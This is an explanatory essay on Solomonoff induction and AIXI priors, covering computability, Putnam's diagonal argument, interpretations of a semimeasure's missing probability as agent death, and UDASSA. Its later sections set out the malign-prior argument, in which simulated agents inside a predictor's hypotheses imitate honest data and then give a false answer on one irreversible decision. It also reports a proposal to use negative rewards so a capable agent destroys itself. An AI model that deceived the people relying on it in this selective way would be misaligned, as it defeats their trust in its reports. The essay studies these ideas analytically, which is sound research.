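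Some subjectivists also require regularity, which means giving everything possible a positive probability. AIXI's universal priors similarly give a positive probability to every environment in their class. Regularity rules out the gambler who could never learn that the coin was two-headed. But it allows a probability of 0.999 for any absurd hypothesis, while it doesn't allow a probability of zero for the same hypothesis.

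Ramsey wanted degrees of belief to be more than coherent. He held that when a person sees a yellow toadstool, the best degree of confidence that it is poisonous is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are poisonous. We can judge beliefs about toadstools by this standard, but not a prior over worlds, because we can't examine a sample of worlds.

Sterkenburg concludes from the absence of a universal prior that people who build learning systems should work out which assumptions their method makes and where those assumptions are appropriate. This is sensible advice for a designer who already knows something about where the system will be used, but an ideal prior was supposed to serve a reasoner who knows nothing yet.

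### Whether a prior can be mistaken

If one world is real and the weights are beliefs about it, a prior is more accurate the more weight it gives to that world. But an inaccurate prior can still be reasonable. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads has not made an error when it lands tails, and a prior that gave our world a tiny weight may have been reasonable too. To call a prior unreasonable, we need a standard that applies before any observation, such as Williamson's intrinsic plausibility.

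If all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one the reasoner is in, even a prior's accuracy depends on the reasoner's world. A prior that serves the inhabitants of X well will mislead the inhabitants of Y. If worlds have degrees of reality, a prior is mistaken whenever it differs from those degrees, but nobody knows how to measure them.

A caring measure can't be false, though a person can be wrong about what she cares about, and a designer can give a machine weights that don't match the designer's own values. On the strict subjectivist view, the only possible faults are incoherence and failure to update correctly. Defining probabilities by betting odds allows only the same two faults, but it also leaves open how much of a betting price reflects belief and how much reflects value.

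These differences affect how we can judge the agent with the two levers. When R1 has 5 bits and R0 has 3, the agent stays with the left lever forever and may miss half of the available reward. If there are facts about how plausible a hypothesis is before any evidence, the agent's prior may have been wrong about R1. If the weights express caring, the agent did what was best by its own weights, and the designer can object only that they differ from her own. A strict subjectivist could not fault the agent, since its weights were coherent and it updated them correctly.

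## Choosing which hypotheses the prior covers

A designer has to decide which hypotheses get a positive weight, because they can't all have one. The weights must add up to 1, which is only possible if the hypotheses with positive weight fit into a list, even an endless one, and there are too many infinite sequences of 0s and 1s to list. We can list programs, shortest first, because each one is a finite string of bits. A prior over programs covers every pattern that a fixed procedure could generate.

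The prior also covers random processes, and it gives every finite record a nonzero probability, since some program contains the whole record and prints it. It excludes only endless patterns that no program can produce. Anyone who uses it as a set of beliefs about the world therefore assumes that nature is computable, an assumption Sterkenburg finds hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature didn't share statisticians' computational limits.

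### The aliens' black box

The best-known uncomputable pattern comes from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If one could, we could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers the question correctly for every program.

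Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who offer to sell us such oracles. They say that some laws of physics are uncomputable and that their sealed black boxes can answer one halting question per hour. Our scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. Many people are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior covers only computable worlds, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, as the gambler did with the two-headed coin, and attributes the sample's record to chance. Dai argues that enough evidence could lead people to take the claim seriously, so the prior doesn't fully capture how we learn.

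A reasoner with the Solomonoff prior would do better than the AI in the story. Suppose the scientists ask about 1,000 programs. An ordinary program can give all 1,000 answers if it contains the number of them that halt. It runs them in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will. The number takes about 10 bits, so the prior gives 1,000 correct answers far more probability than the chance of guessing them all by tossing a coin. But every program of this kind eventually fails as the questions continue. The reasoner may trust the box's next answer while remaining certain that the box will eventually be wrong.

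It is also unclear how much the scientists' tests could show. Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, raised the possibility that the aliens had merely found a fast method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check. We can confirm that a program halts by running it for long enough, but confirming that it never halts requires a proof, and some programs that never halt have no such proof. A powerful enough ordinary computer could therefore pass every test whose result we can confirm. In the discussion of Dai's later post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a reader asked whether anything except intuition suggests that the prior would be wrong about the box. Probably nothing does, but the intuition only requires a small positive probability, which further evidence could raise or lower.

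Using a stronger machine extends the prior to more hypotheses but still leaves some out. If the prior covers every program that can consult a halting oracle, the aliens' claim gets some probability. But no such program can decide which programs of this kind halt, so the new prior gives zero probability to a device that can. Dai had earlier proposed measuring complexity by the length of an object's shortest description in set theory, which covers far more than programs do. This prior still gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory, because no formula of set theory can define which of those statements are true.

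Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, then gave an argument against every candidate for a universal prior. For any well-defined prior P, there is a first object, in some fixed order, to which P gives less than a certain extremely small probability. That description of the object is short. If short descriptions deserve high probability, the object should have much more than P gives it, so P isn't universal. A reader of Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that the description shouldn't count because nobody can use it to compute the object. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds the object and shows it to us. The argument will therefore persuade mainly those who already think uncomputable physics deserves some weight.

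### Matching every computable predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and decision theory, replied to Dai that the Solomonoff prior is meant to predict as well as any computable method, whatever the universe is like, so it doesn't need to assume that the universe is computable. If people reason computably, their reasoning is already in the mixture, even when it is about uncomputable things.

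The mathematics behind this reply is short. Suppose a computable predictor μ has weight w in the universal mixture ξ. The mixture is a sum of positive terms, and one of them is w × μ(x), so for every finite sequence x

ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x)

Mathematicians call this property dominance. Now score each prediction by its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. A prediction made with certainty costs nothing if it is right, a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. The total loss over a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence, so dominance implies that

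total loss of ξ ≤ total loss of μ + log₂(1/w)

If μ has a weight of 2^(−100), the mixture never falls more than 100 bits behind it, even on an infinite sequence. This bound holds whatever the source of the data, whereas Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors requires a computable source. Sterkenburg accordingly distinguishes reliability, or finding the truth if it is computable, from optimality, or doing about as well as any rival method.

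The reply largely answers the case of the black box. Someone who believes in the box can't predict its next answer, because she isn't an oracle herself, but she can rely on the answers it gives. For example, if the box's answer is that a program never halts, she can expect the program to keep running. This rule is computable, so it is part of the mixture, and a Solomonoff reasoner will soon rely on the box about as much as she does.

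A reader in the discussion of *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* proposed a harder test. The aliens sell us a sheet of paper with what they say are the first thousand bits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a random program halts. We verify a few bits quickly and a few more over the next generations. Once the reasoner has seen the sheet, a short program can predict that each newly verified bit will match the one on the paper. Each match counts as evidence for that program, and dominance limits how much worse the mixture's predictions can be overall than the program's. The reader argued that Solomonoff's method would give the next bit on the sheet only a 50 per cent chance of being correct, however many we had verified, because the bits of omega have no computable pattern. That would be right if the reasoner had to predict omega without the sheet.

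Dai found more convincing counterexamples by considering bets instead of predictions. Suppose a being with a hypercomputer, a machine that can do uncomputable calculations, works out which bit the Solomonoff reasoner considers more likely and always produces the other one. The reasoner guesses wrong every time, while someone who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that log loss is the better measure, and that he expected the reasoner's probabilities to approach 50 per cent, so that it loses only a limited amount to someone who treats the bits as coin tosses. Dominance guarantees this limit on the loss but doesn't limit the number of wrong guesses.

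Yudkowsky asked for an example without a malicious superintelligence, and Dai gave one based on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. The sequence has BB(1) ones, then a zero, then BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, and so on. A bet on 1 always pays 2^(−100), while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A person can prove that always betting on 1 is best after the first few rounds, because the runs of ones are so long. The Solomonoff reasoner bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100), which happens at positions with short descriptions, such as the point where a run becomes exactly twice as long as the previous one. It loses a little in run after run, and its total loss grows without limit.

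This shows that the guarantee for predictions doesn't extend to every decision. The practical effect is small, though, because no single mistake loses more than 2^(−100). If the discount factors add up to 1, as in AIXI's definition, the total loss is also at most 2^(−100). Abram Demski, another participant, raised a different problem. Some uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, and they match every computable predictor too, so the reply gives no reason to choose Solomonoff's over them.

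The reply is also less helpful if the weights are a caring measure. A weight of zero then means that the agent doesn't care what happens in uncomputable worlds, even if it forecasts them accurately.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The mixture matches every computable predictor but isn't computable itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that this is unavoidable. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam was attacking Carnap's inductive logic, which Putnam saw as an attempt to design a universal learning machine. Putnam required such a machine to eventually learn every computable pattern, since human scientists could, and to be computable, since otherwise no one could follow its method.

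No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, because we can use the predictor itself to construct one that it will never learn. At each step, we calculate the probability it gives to the next bit being a 1. If this is above 1/2, we make the bit a 0, and otherwise we make it a 1.

For example, with two kinds of object and λ = 2, Carnap's formula gives a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1) / (t + 2) that the next bit after t bits is a 1.

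| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010…, an obvious pattern that Carnap's formula misses because it counts the 1s and ignores their order. A better predictor would learn to alternate, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence on which that predictor fails. We can always compute the sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, writing down a bit to which it gives probability at most 1/2. The predictor therefore loses at least 1 bit per step, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

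If we add that program to the predictor's list of hypotheses, we get a new computable predictor, and the same construction works on it. We also can't add all the computable patterns at once. They would fit in an infinite list, but no program can produce that list, because it would have to determine which programs keep printing forever.

Carnap answered that he would consider only laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law about which colour occurs at prime-numbered positions. This restriction avoids the argument, because a computable predictor can learn all laws of that kind, but the restriction also abandons universality. Putnam insisted that scientists could discover the prime-number law and that an adequate inductive logic should be able to as well.

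Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by proposing theories. His alternative method uses the earliest proposed theory that fits all the data so far, so it eventually settles on any true computable theory that someone proposes. Sterkenburg argues that a specific version of this method is in the same position as a specific prior. If a program supplies the theories, it will leave some patterns out, and if the theories come from outside, a Bayesian could add them to the prior too.

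### The escape through semimeasures

Programs suggest a way around the argument, because a computer can list all of them if we accept some that don't always give an answer. Suppose a computer could list exactly the computable functions that give an answer for every number. Then we could compute a new function whose answer for n is 1 more than the nth function's answer for n. This function would also give an answer for every number, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no computer can produce such a list. The contradiction disappears if the list also includes programs that sometimes run forever without answering. The new function may then be on the list, say in place k. Its answer for k would have to be 1 more than itself, so it gives no answer for k.

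Solomonoff, and more rigorously Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin around 1970, did the same for probabilities. They admitted machines that may stop printing partway through a sequence. The probabilities that come out of such a machine form a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities of the two continuations of x may add up to less than the probability of x:

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

They also accepted a weaker kind of computability. To estimate the Solomonoff prior of x, we run all programs side by side and add 2^(−n) whenever an n-bit program prints x. The estimate never falls and approaches the true value from below, but we never know how close it is. A computer can list all semimeasures that we can approximate in this way. Their universal mixture dominates each of them, and we can approximate it from below too, so it belongs to the same class. This looks like a universal learning machine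 that satisfies weaker versions of both of Putnam's conditions.

Sterkenburg holds that the escape fails, because a prediction is a ratio of two sequence probabilities. The probability that a 1 follows the sequence x is M(x1) / M(x). Suppose we first estimate M(x1) at 0.10 and M(x) at 0.20, which gives a prediction of 50 per cent. After more computing, the estimates rise to 0.12 and 0.30, and the prediction falls to 40 per cent. Later they reach 0.24 and 0.32, and it rises to 75 per cent. The ratio can move either way even though both estimates only increase. It converges, so the predictions are computable in the limit, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

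Leike and Hutter first proved in 2015 that no program can approximate these predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof that uses Putnam's method. Suppose a program could. We start a run of 1s. A sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable, so the predictor must at some point give the next 1 a probability above 1/2, and the program will eventually find such a point. We put a 0 there, start another run of 1s, and repeat. The whole sequence is computable, so the predictor should learn it, but it gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

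Putnam's argument still applies if we accept all predictors that are computable in the limit and look for the best of them. The sequence is then constructed with the help of a halting oracle, and the same happens at every higher level. Dai found the same problem when he tried stronger machines. In practice, anyone who wants a prediction also has to stop computing at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and there is some computable pattern that it can't learn. (Two such approximations may also disagree forever.) If no program can determine when to stop, we can't really use the method.

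Comparing the Solomonoff prior only with computable rivals is hard to justify if its defenders excuse its uncomputability by saying that an ideal prior is meant for a reasoner with unlimited time and memory. A reasoner that can calculate the prior exactly can do things that no program can, and a world containing that reasoner would be one of the uncomputable worlds that the prior excludes. Sterkenburg adds that if we give up on computability, we might as well use a mixture of the computable probability measures alone. This mixture still learns every computable pattern, and its probabilities add up to 1.

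### What the missing probability means

Suppose M(x) = 0.40, M(x0) = 0.10 and M(x1) = 0.24. After x, the next bit is a 0 with probability 25 per cent and a 1 with probability 60 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent comes from programs that print x and then run forever without printing anything more.

If we take such a program literally as a hypothesis about the world, the missing 15 per cent is the probability that the sequence ends here. This makes little difference to a forecaster, who has nothing left to predict after the end. An agent has to decide how good or bad an ending would be. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the agent's death, because an agent that receives no further observation can't take another action. They define the probability of death after an action as

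1 − the sum of the probabilities of all possible next observations and rewards

AIXI's formula for expected reward implicitly gives death a value of 0. Outcomes that never arrive add nothing to the sum, so the agent behaves as if dying meant entering a state where its reward is 0 forever. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing can be worse than this. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid any action that leads to certain death if some other action has a positive value.

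This changes if we subtract 1 from every reward. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and receive 0.5 at every step, or jump off a cliff. With discount factors that add up to 1, staying is worth 0.5 and jumping is worth 0, so it stays. After the subtraction, staying is worth −0.5 and jumping is still worth 0, so it jumps. Subtracting a constant from all rewards normally doesn't change an agent's choices. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safety device, so that a system would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

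Under the death reading, an agent also becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk, even if its environment is dangerous. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one of them kills it with probability 1/2 at each step. If it survives one step, Bayes's rule reduces the dangerous environment's weight from 1/2 to 1/3. After ten steps, the weight is 1/1,025. This happens because the agent can only observe its own survival, which always favours the safe environment. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows goes to zero, even if the true environment is dangerous. It may still believe that other paths are deadly. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, it gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

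Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt the death reading. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. It would be surprising if it did, since the missing probability measures how many short programs get stuck. Sterkenburg similarly objects that if the end of the world is a possible event, we could represent it by a symbol in the data, like any other event, instead of leaving probability out.

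The missing probability may instead be a defect of the predictor. In that case, some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, and the reasoner can ignore them and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. In the example above, 25 and 60 per cent become about 29 and 71 per cent. Solomonoff proposed a normalization of this kind, under which the agent never expects its history to end.

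Wyeth and Hutter prefer to interpret the gap as ignorance. On this view, the reasoner does not know how the 15 per cent is divided between the two continuations. Its beliefs therefore form a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, in which the probability of a 0 ranges from 25 to 40 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter study a decision rule for such sets, the Choquet integral, which in this case gives each policy its lowest expected value over the set. An agent that maximizes this value chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value.

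These readings lead to different choices in the following environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that nothing comes back and the interaction ends. The discount factors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending is worth nothing, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The other values in the table come from treating an ending differently.

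| How the agent treats the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Defect, removed by normalization | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |

In the third row, the worst that can follow a gap is a reward of 1 at every later step, so the agent has little reason to avoid the gap. If a reward of 0 is possible, the worst case is 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree when the rewards include 0 and none are negative, so AIXI's usual definition is compatible with both readings.

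The two readings lead to different choices when we subtract 1 from every reward. On the ignorance reading, the worst case falls by the same amount as everything else, so the agent's choices stay the same and it has no reason to jump off the cliff. Its growing confidence is also less strange on this reading. A hypothesis that gave only half of its probability to what happened rightly loses weight relative to one that gave all of it, but this doesn't imply that the agent is safe from death.

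Another advantage of worst-case values is that, for suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is generally impossible on the death reading if rewards can be negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter point out that this doesn't directly make AIXI easier to approximate. They also concede that ignorance doesn't justify pessimism, since an agent could just as well assume the best about the missing probability, or something in between. They suggest that a philosophically justified normalization might be better. Solomonoff's normalization would need a further defence, because its probabilities are computable only in the limit. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts such probabilities shouldn't start from a mixture of all measures computable in the limit.

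## Deciding whether programs describe worlds or one observer's data

The Solomonoff prior assigns weights to programs that print data, and the data always belong to some observer. A program that calculates the whole history of a universe must also find a camera in that universe and read its signal to print what the camera records. Dai's four readings treated the weights as weights on worlds, but a program in this prior either specifies a world and a place in it or prints the data without involving any world.

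### Laws plus a pointer

Suppose a program uses L bits to specify a universe's laws and starting conditions, and P bits for the pointer, the instructions for finding the observer and reading the data. The program is L + P bits long, so its weight is 2^(−(L + P)).

P may be fairly small. The visible universe has about 2.5 × 10^83 times the volume of a human brain, so specifying one brain-sized region takes about 277 bits. Specifying a tenth of a second within 13.8 billion years takes another 62. The pointer also needs rules for translating the motion of particles into data, and nobody knows how long those are. But an hour of video contains billions of bits, so laws plus a pointer could still be far shorter than a program that contains the data. Matolcsi suggests a pointer that finds the coldest spot in the history of the universe, which is probably in a laboratory on Earth, and gives a distance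 and a number of years from there.

The table compares three programs that have printed the same data so far.

| | Laws (L) | Pointer (P) | Total | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World X | 400 bits | 350 bits | 750 bits | 1 |
| World X with a landmark near the observer | 400 bits | 347 bits | 747 bits | 8 |
| World Y | 405 bits | 335 bits | 740 bits | 1,024 |

Each bit cut from a program doubles its weight, whether the bit comes from the laws or the pointer. A prior over laws alone would give X 32 times the weight of Y. The Solomonoff prior instead gives Y 1,024 times the weight of X, because locating the observer in Y takes fewer bits. New data won't change this ratio as long as both programs predict the data equally well.

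A hypothesis can also pick the observer's location at random, which takes only a short instruction. But with 2^339 possible locations, it gives the data from any one of them a probability of 2^(−339), which cancels the advantage of its shorter length.

One reader of Matolcsi's essay doubts that the shortest program consists of laws and a pointer, because there are probably clever constructions that nobody has thought of. A program that simulates our whole universe might even be longer than the raw data, since it would need the exact starting conditions and the results of countless quantum events. The reader imagines someone who saves everything they see on a hard drive, to send to a predictor in another universe. A program that reads the hard drive and then prints zeros may be shorter than one that reads the data from the person's eyes, and it would predict that they are about to see nothing.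 Matolcsi accepts that better programs may exist but can't think of one. Even if the shortest program does consist of laws and a pointer, their lengths need not simply add up, since the pointer might reuse some of the bits of the laws.

### UDASSA

In *UD + ASSA* (short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), Finney (2005) made this structure the basis of a theory about what exists and what an observer should expect. The idea came from Dai, and Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* also credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark.

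Finney applied the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal distribution, to anything that a string of bits can describe. That includes an observer-moment, a stretch of conscious experience too short for any noticeable change. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, each of us should regard our present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the prior's weights. Finney expected most of the weight of observers like us to come from programs that first produce a universe and then pick out the observer in it.

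The theory would fail without a penalty for the pointer's length. A very short program prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and one of those numbers, in binary, describes your present experience. If every number on the list received the program's full weight, you should expect to exist only as a number in a list. But a pointer to the right number is about as long as the number itself, so the counting program gives your experience almost no weight.

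Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote about UDASSA in 2011, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out its attractions and problems in 2021; LessWrong's *UDASSA* lists both essays. One attraction is that it can handle infinitely many observers. Suppose a world contains identical people in infinitely many numbered rooms. They can't all have the same positive probability, but UDASSA can give them unequal weights that add up to 1. For example, if the pointer names the room in a code that uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on, the weights are 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/32 and so on.

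UDASSA also helps with Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance from scattered particles long after the stars have died. If the universe lasts forever, they may infinitely outnumber ordinary brains. Most take so many bits to locate that they have very little weight. Some weight remains, because a program can find an ordinary person and then search for the first later copy, which takes only a fixed number of extra bits.

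The theory goes wrong in the same example, because it gives 64 times as much weight to the person in room 1 as to the person in room 10, although they differ only in their room numbers. Suppose you wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other time. The weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so each time you should be 80 per cent sure that you are in room 1. You would accept a bet that pays $1 in room 1 and costs $3 in room 2, since your expected gain is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $3 = $0.20. But you make this bet in both rooms, so you always lose $2 overall. If the weights instead measure how much you care, you don't believe anything false, but you care four times as much about yourself in room 1 as in room 2.

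Room numbers are only an illustration. The shortest pointer might depend on the size of a brain or on its distance from a landmark, and nobody knows which, so UDASSA is hard to apply to any real case with a definite result. People could also try to raise their own weight by making themselves easier to point to. If a civilization built the largest golden obelisk in the universe, a short pointer could specify the people beside it, and rival civilizations would have a reason to build larger ones.

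### Dai's rejection of UDASSA

Dai later gave up the theory. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, imagines a mad scientist who has uploaded your mind to a computer. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 copies of you. You then have to guess whether it landed on 0. If you were copied, all 91 of you give the same answer. If you guess correctly, your family receives financial support.

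If every copy counts equally, you should be 91 per cent sure that the die landed on 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer helps the family in nine cases out of ten. The number of copies makes no difference to the family, so the decision depends on the weight of the outcomes you care about, not the weight of your own observer-moment.

Finney replied that the case would be much the same with 91 different people in place of the copies. You would then have good reason to think you were in the larger group, but you would still answer "no" for your family's sake. So the case shows that a decision may not depend on the probability of being in the larger group, but it doesn't show that the probability is wrong.

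A reader of *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, where Dai reposted the argument, questioned the 91 per cent figure, arguing that the program needs extra bits to specify which copy you are and that this would bring the probability back down to 10 per cent. Whether it does depends on how the program locates you. If it finds the group first and then picks a copy by number, the 91 copies share the weight that a single person would have had. If it uses coordinates in space, each copy has as much weight as a single person would, so together they have 91 times as much.

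In *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai added that if nobody draws observer-moments at random, we don't need objective weights for the draw. The weights can then be a caring measure. Matolcsi reaches a similar view in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), which replaces UDASSA with a subjective allocation of care to different worlds and moments.

### Simulators inside the prior

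Rejecting UDASSA doesn't remove pointers from the Solomonoff prior. Anyone who predicts data with the prior still gives weight to every short program that produces that data, and some of those programs may involve deliberate imitation.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a case where this would matter. People give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. If the predictor is good, everyone else can act on the person's conclusions today.

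Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", meaning that its predictions might serve the goals of agents inside its hypotheses. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument in detail. It needs the following premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes where intelligent life evolves. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with simple rules and very complex behaviour, takes as little as 6 bytes in some programming languages. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could cover the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a choice of output.
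2. The inhabitants can control the program's output, which might be the state of one cell at regular intervals.
3. Some of them realize that people in other universes use priors that give weight to this output, and they want to influence what those people do.
4. They can learn enough about those people to imitate their data. This may take enormous amounts of computing, but the prior penalizes only the length of a program, not its running time.
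5. Programs that print the imitation have at least a substantial share of the weight, compared with programs that read the real source.
6. The people who use the prior act on a prediction before later data can show that it was false.

The simulators then imitate the sensor perfectly until an important question comes up, when they give the answer that suits them. If their program has the same weight as the one that always predicts the sensor correctly, the predictor assigns their answer a 50 per cent probability.

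### Counting the simulators' bits

The fifth premise is the hardest to assess, because the simulators also have to specify the sensor. A program that reads one output prints only one sequence, so the simulators need many outputs to imitate many sensors, and the program needs extra bits to select the right one.

Suppose their universe and a basic output take S bits, while the honest program takes L + P. If the simulators imitated every observer in proportion to that observer's weight in the prior, selecting the right output would take another L + P bits, and the honest program would have 2^S times as much weight as theirs. But they have no reason to imitate observers who never use the prior for anything important. If the observers worth imitating have only a fraction 2^(−a) of the total weight, ignoring the others saves a bits. The simulators' program then has a length of

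S + L + P − a

The simulators' program is shorter than the honest program if a is greater than S. If S is 128 bits (Xu's 16 bytes) and a is 138 bits, the simulators' program would have 1,024 times the weight of the honest program.

Nobody has a good estimate of a. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits a given group of simulators, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together, these figures save only 30 to 40 bits. Xu also estimates that identifying such a decision takes a million bytes or more, which would be far more than enough. That estimate seems too high if the honest program is short, because the simulators can't save more than L + P bits. It is more plausible if the honest program has to record a great many random events from the observer's past.

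A program without simulators might make the same saving. It could include an instruction to favour observers who use the prior to make important decisions, and then output their data unaltered. If this instruction takes fewer than S bits, the program without simulators again gets more weight. The instruction is easy to state in English, but nobody knows how to write it as a short program, whereas programmers have already written the Game of Life in a few bytes.

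### Matolcsi's version

Matolcsi's 2026 argument starts from the claim that humanity seems to be living in the millennium when a species either spreads to many planets or dies out. Minds that evolve naturally and live through such a period use only a tiny share of the energy in the universe, whereas a civilization that survives it may capture a large share. Matolcsi supposes a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilization uses a billionth of its resources to simulate minds that believe they are living through this millennium, and he thinks these minds would vastly outweigh the real ones. The argument doesn't require an output that is especially easy to specify.

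A rough calculation supports this. All human brains together use about 1.6 × 10^11 watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26. In one millennium, human brains would use about 4 × 10^(−23) of the energy the Sun gives off over a lifetime of ten billion years. Matolcsi's two factors of one billionth multiply to 10^(−18), which is more than 20,000 times as large. The calculation assumes that the civilization captures most of its star's energy and that a simulated mind needs no more energy than a brain. Matolcsi admits that the real millennium may also have an unusually short pointer, but he doubts that this makes up the difference.

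Short simulations of one person making one decision take the least compute, so there may be more of them. Even a forecast about rain would then depend on what the simulators planned to show next. Matolcsi sees this as a problem for every formal prior he can think of. In practice, he mostly acts as if he were outside a simulation. One reader reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that if we can't tell whether we're in a simulation, our choices affect both cases, so we should do the same in either.

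### Replies to the simulator argument

Dominance offers some protection by limiting the total loss from the simulators' false answers. This would be enough for a weather forecaster, but it doesn't help someone who has to make one irreversible decision, because the simulators can answer every other question correctly and lie only about that one.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then gives false predictions needn't be longer than one that always predicts well. The simulators decide to lie in the course of their history, and that decision isn't written into the program, just as people's plans aren't written into the laws of physics.

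Other critics doubt that the simulators could influence the prior as the argument requires. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that people inside a program can calculate only computable things, and the prior they want to influence isn't computable. They would have to use an approximation, the people inside that approximation would have to use a rougher one, and it isn't clear where this series leads. The simulators may not need an exact calculation, but the objection makes it harder to assume that they could predict the effect of their efforts.

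Life also takes a long time to evolve, so nobody in the Game of Life could control a cell from the beginning. A program that starts reading the cell later needs extra bits. Christiano answers that the program that models the observer's real universe also has to start late, because people appear late in that universe's history. Xu suggests that simulators could spread the computation required over the many universes they hope to influence.

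Simulators with opposite goals might cancel each other out, but one simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision because weight halves with every extra bit of program length. Xu adds that a hundred equally influential groups could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give each a hundredth of the gains on average.

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* sees the problem as more about decision theory than belief. Simulators would manipulate someone's prior only if this changed what the person did, so they have no reason to target a person who reliably refuses to do what they want. This could work for someone who recognizes the situation, but simulators could still gain from universes where people don't recognize it. Xu makes this point about a similar proposal that everyone stop using the prior for decisions.

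Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of AI agents, argues in a review of Xu's essay that the danger arises for any agent that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses that refer directly to its own data, and can reason well enough about other universes, not only for one that uses Solomonoff's prior. Kosoy imagines a being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid in a nearby village. Simulators who focus on its point of view would explain this in fewer bits, because the pointer would be shorter, though they wouldn't make the laws of the wizards' world any simpler.

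A reader answered that no argument of this kind would convince them with more than 95 per cent confidence, and that people usually give more weight to the person in front of them than to abstract possibilities. This describes human caution well, but a Solomonoff reasoner would be cautious in this way only if that followed from the weights. Wyeth takes a more moderate view in the essay on changing his mind. A predictor using the Solomonoff prior doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts, though any real predictor would be. Wyeth thinks this mistake gives the argument some credibility, but he still has many reservations about it.

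### How this differs from the choice of machine

The reference machine determines the lengths S and L + P, so it affects how much weight the simulators get relative to the honest program. The invariance theorem limits this effect to a constant, but a constant of a few dozen bits could decide which has more weight. Data can't correct the result as long as the simulators imitate the real source.

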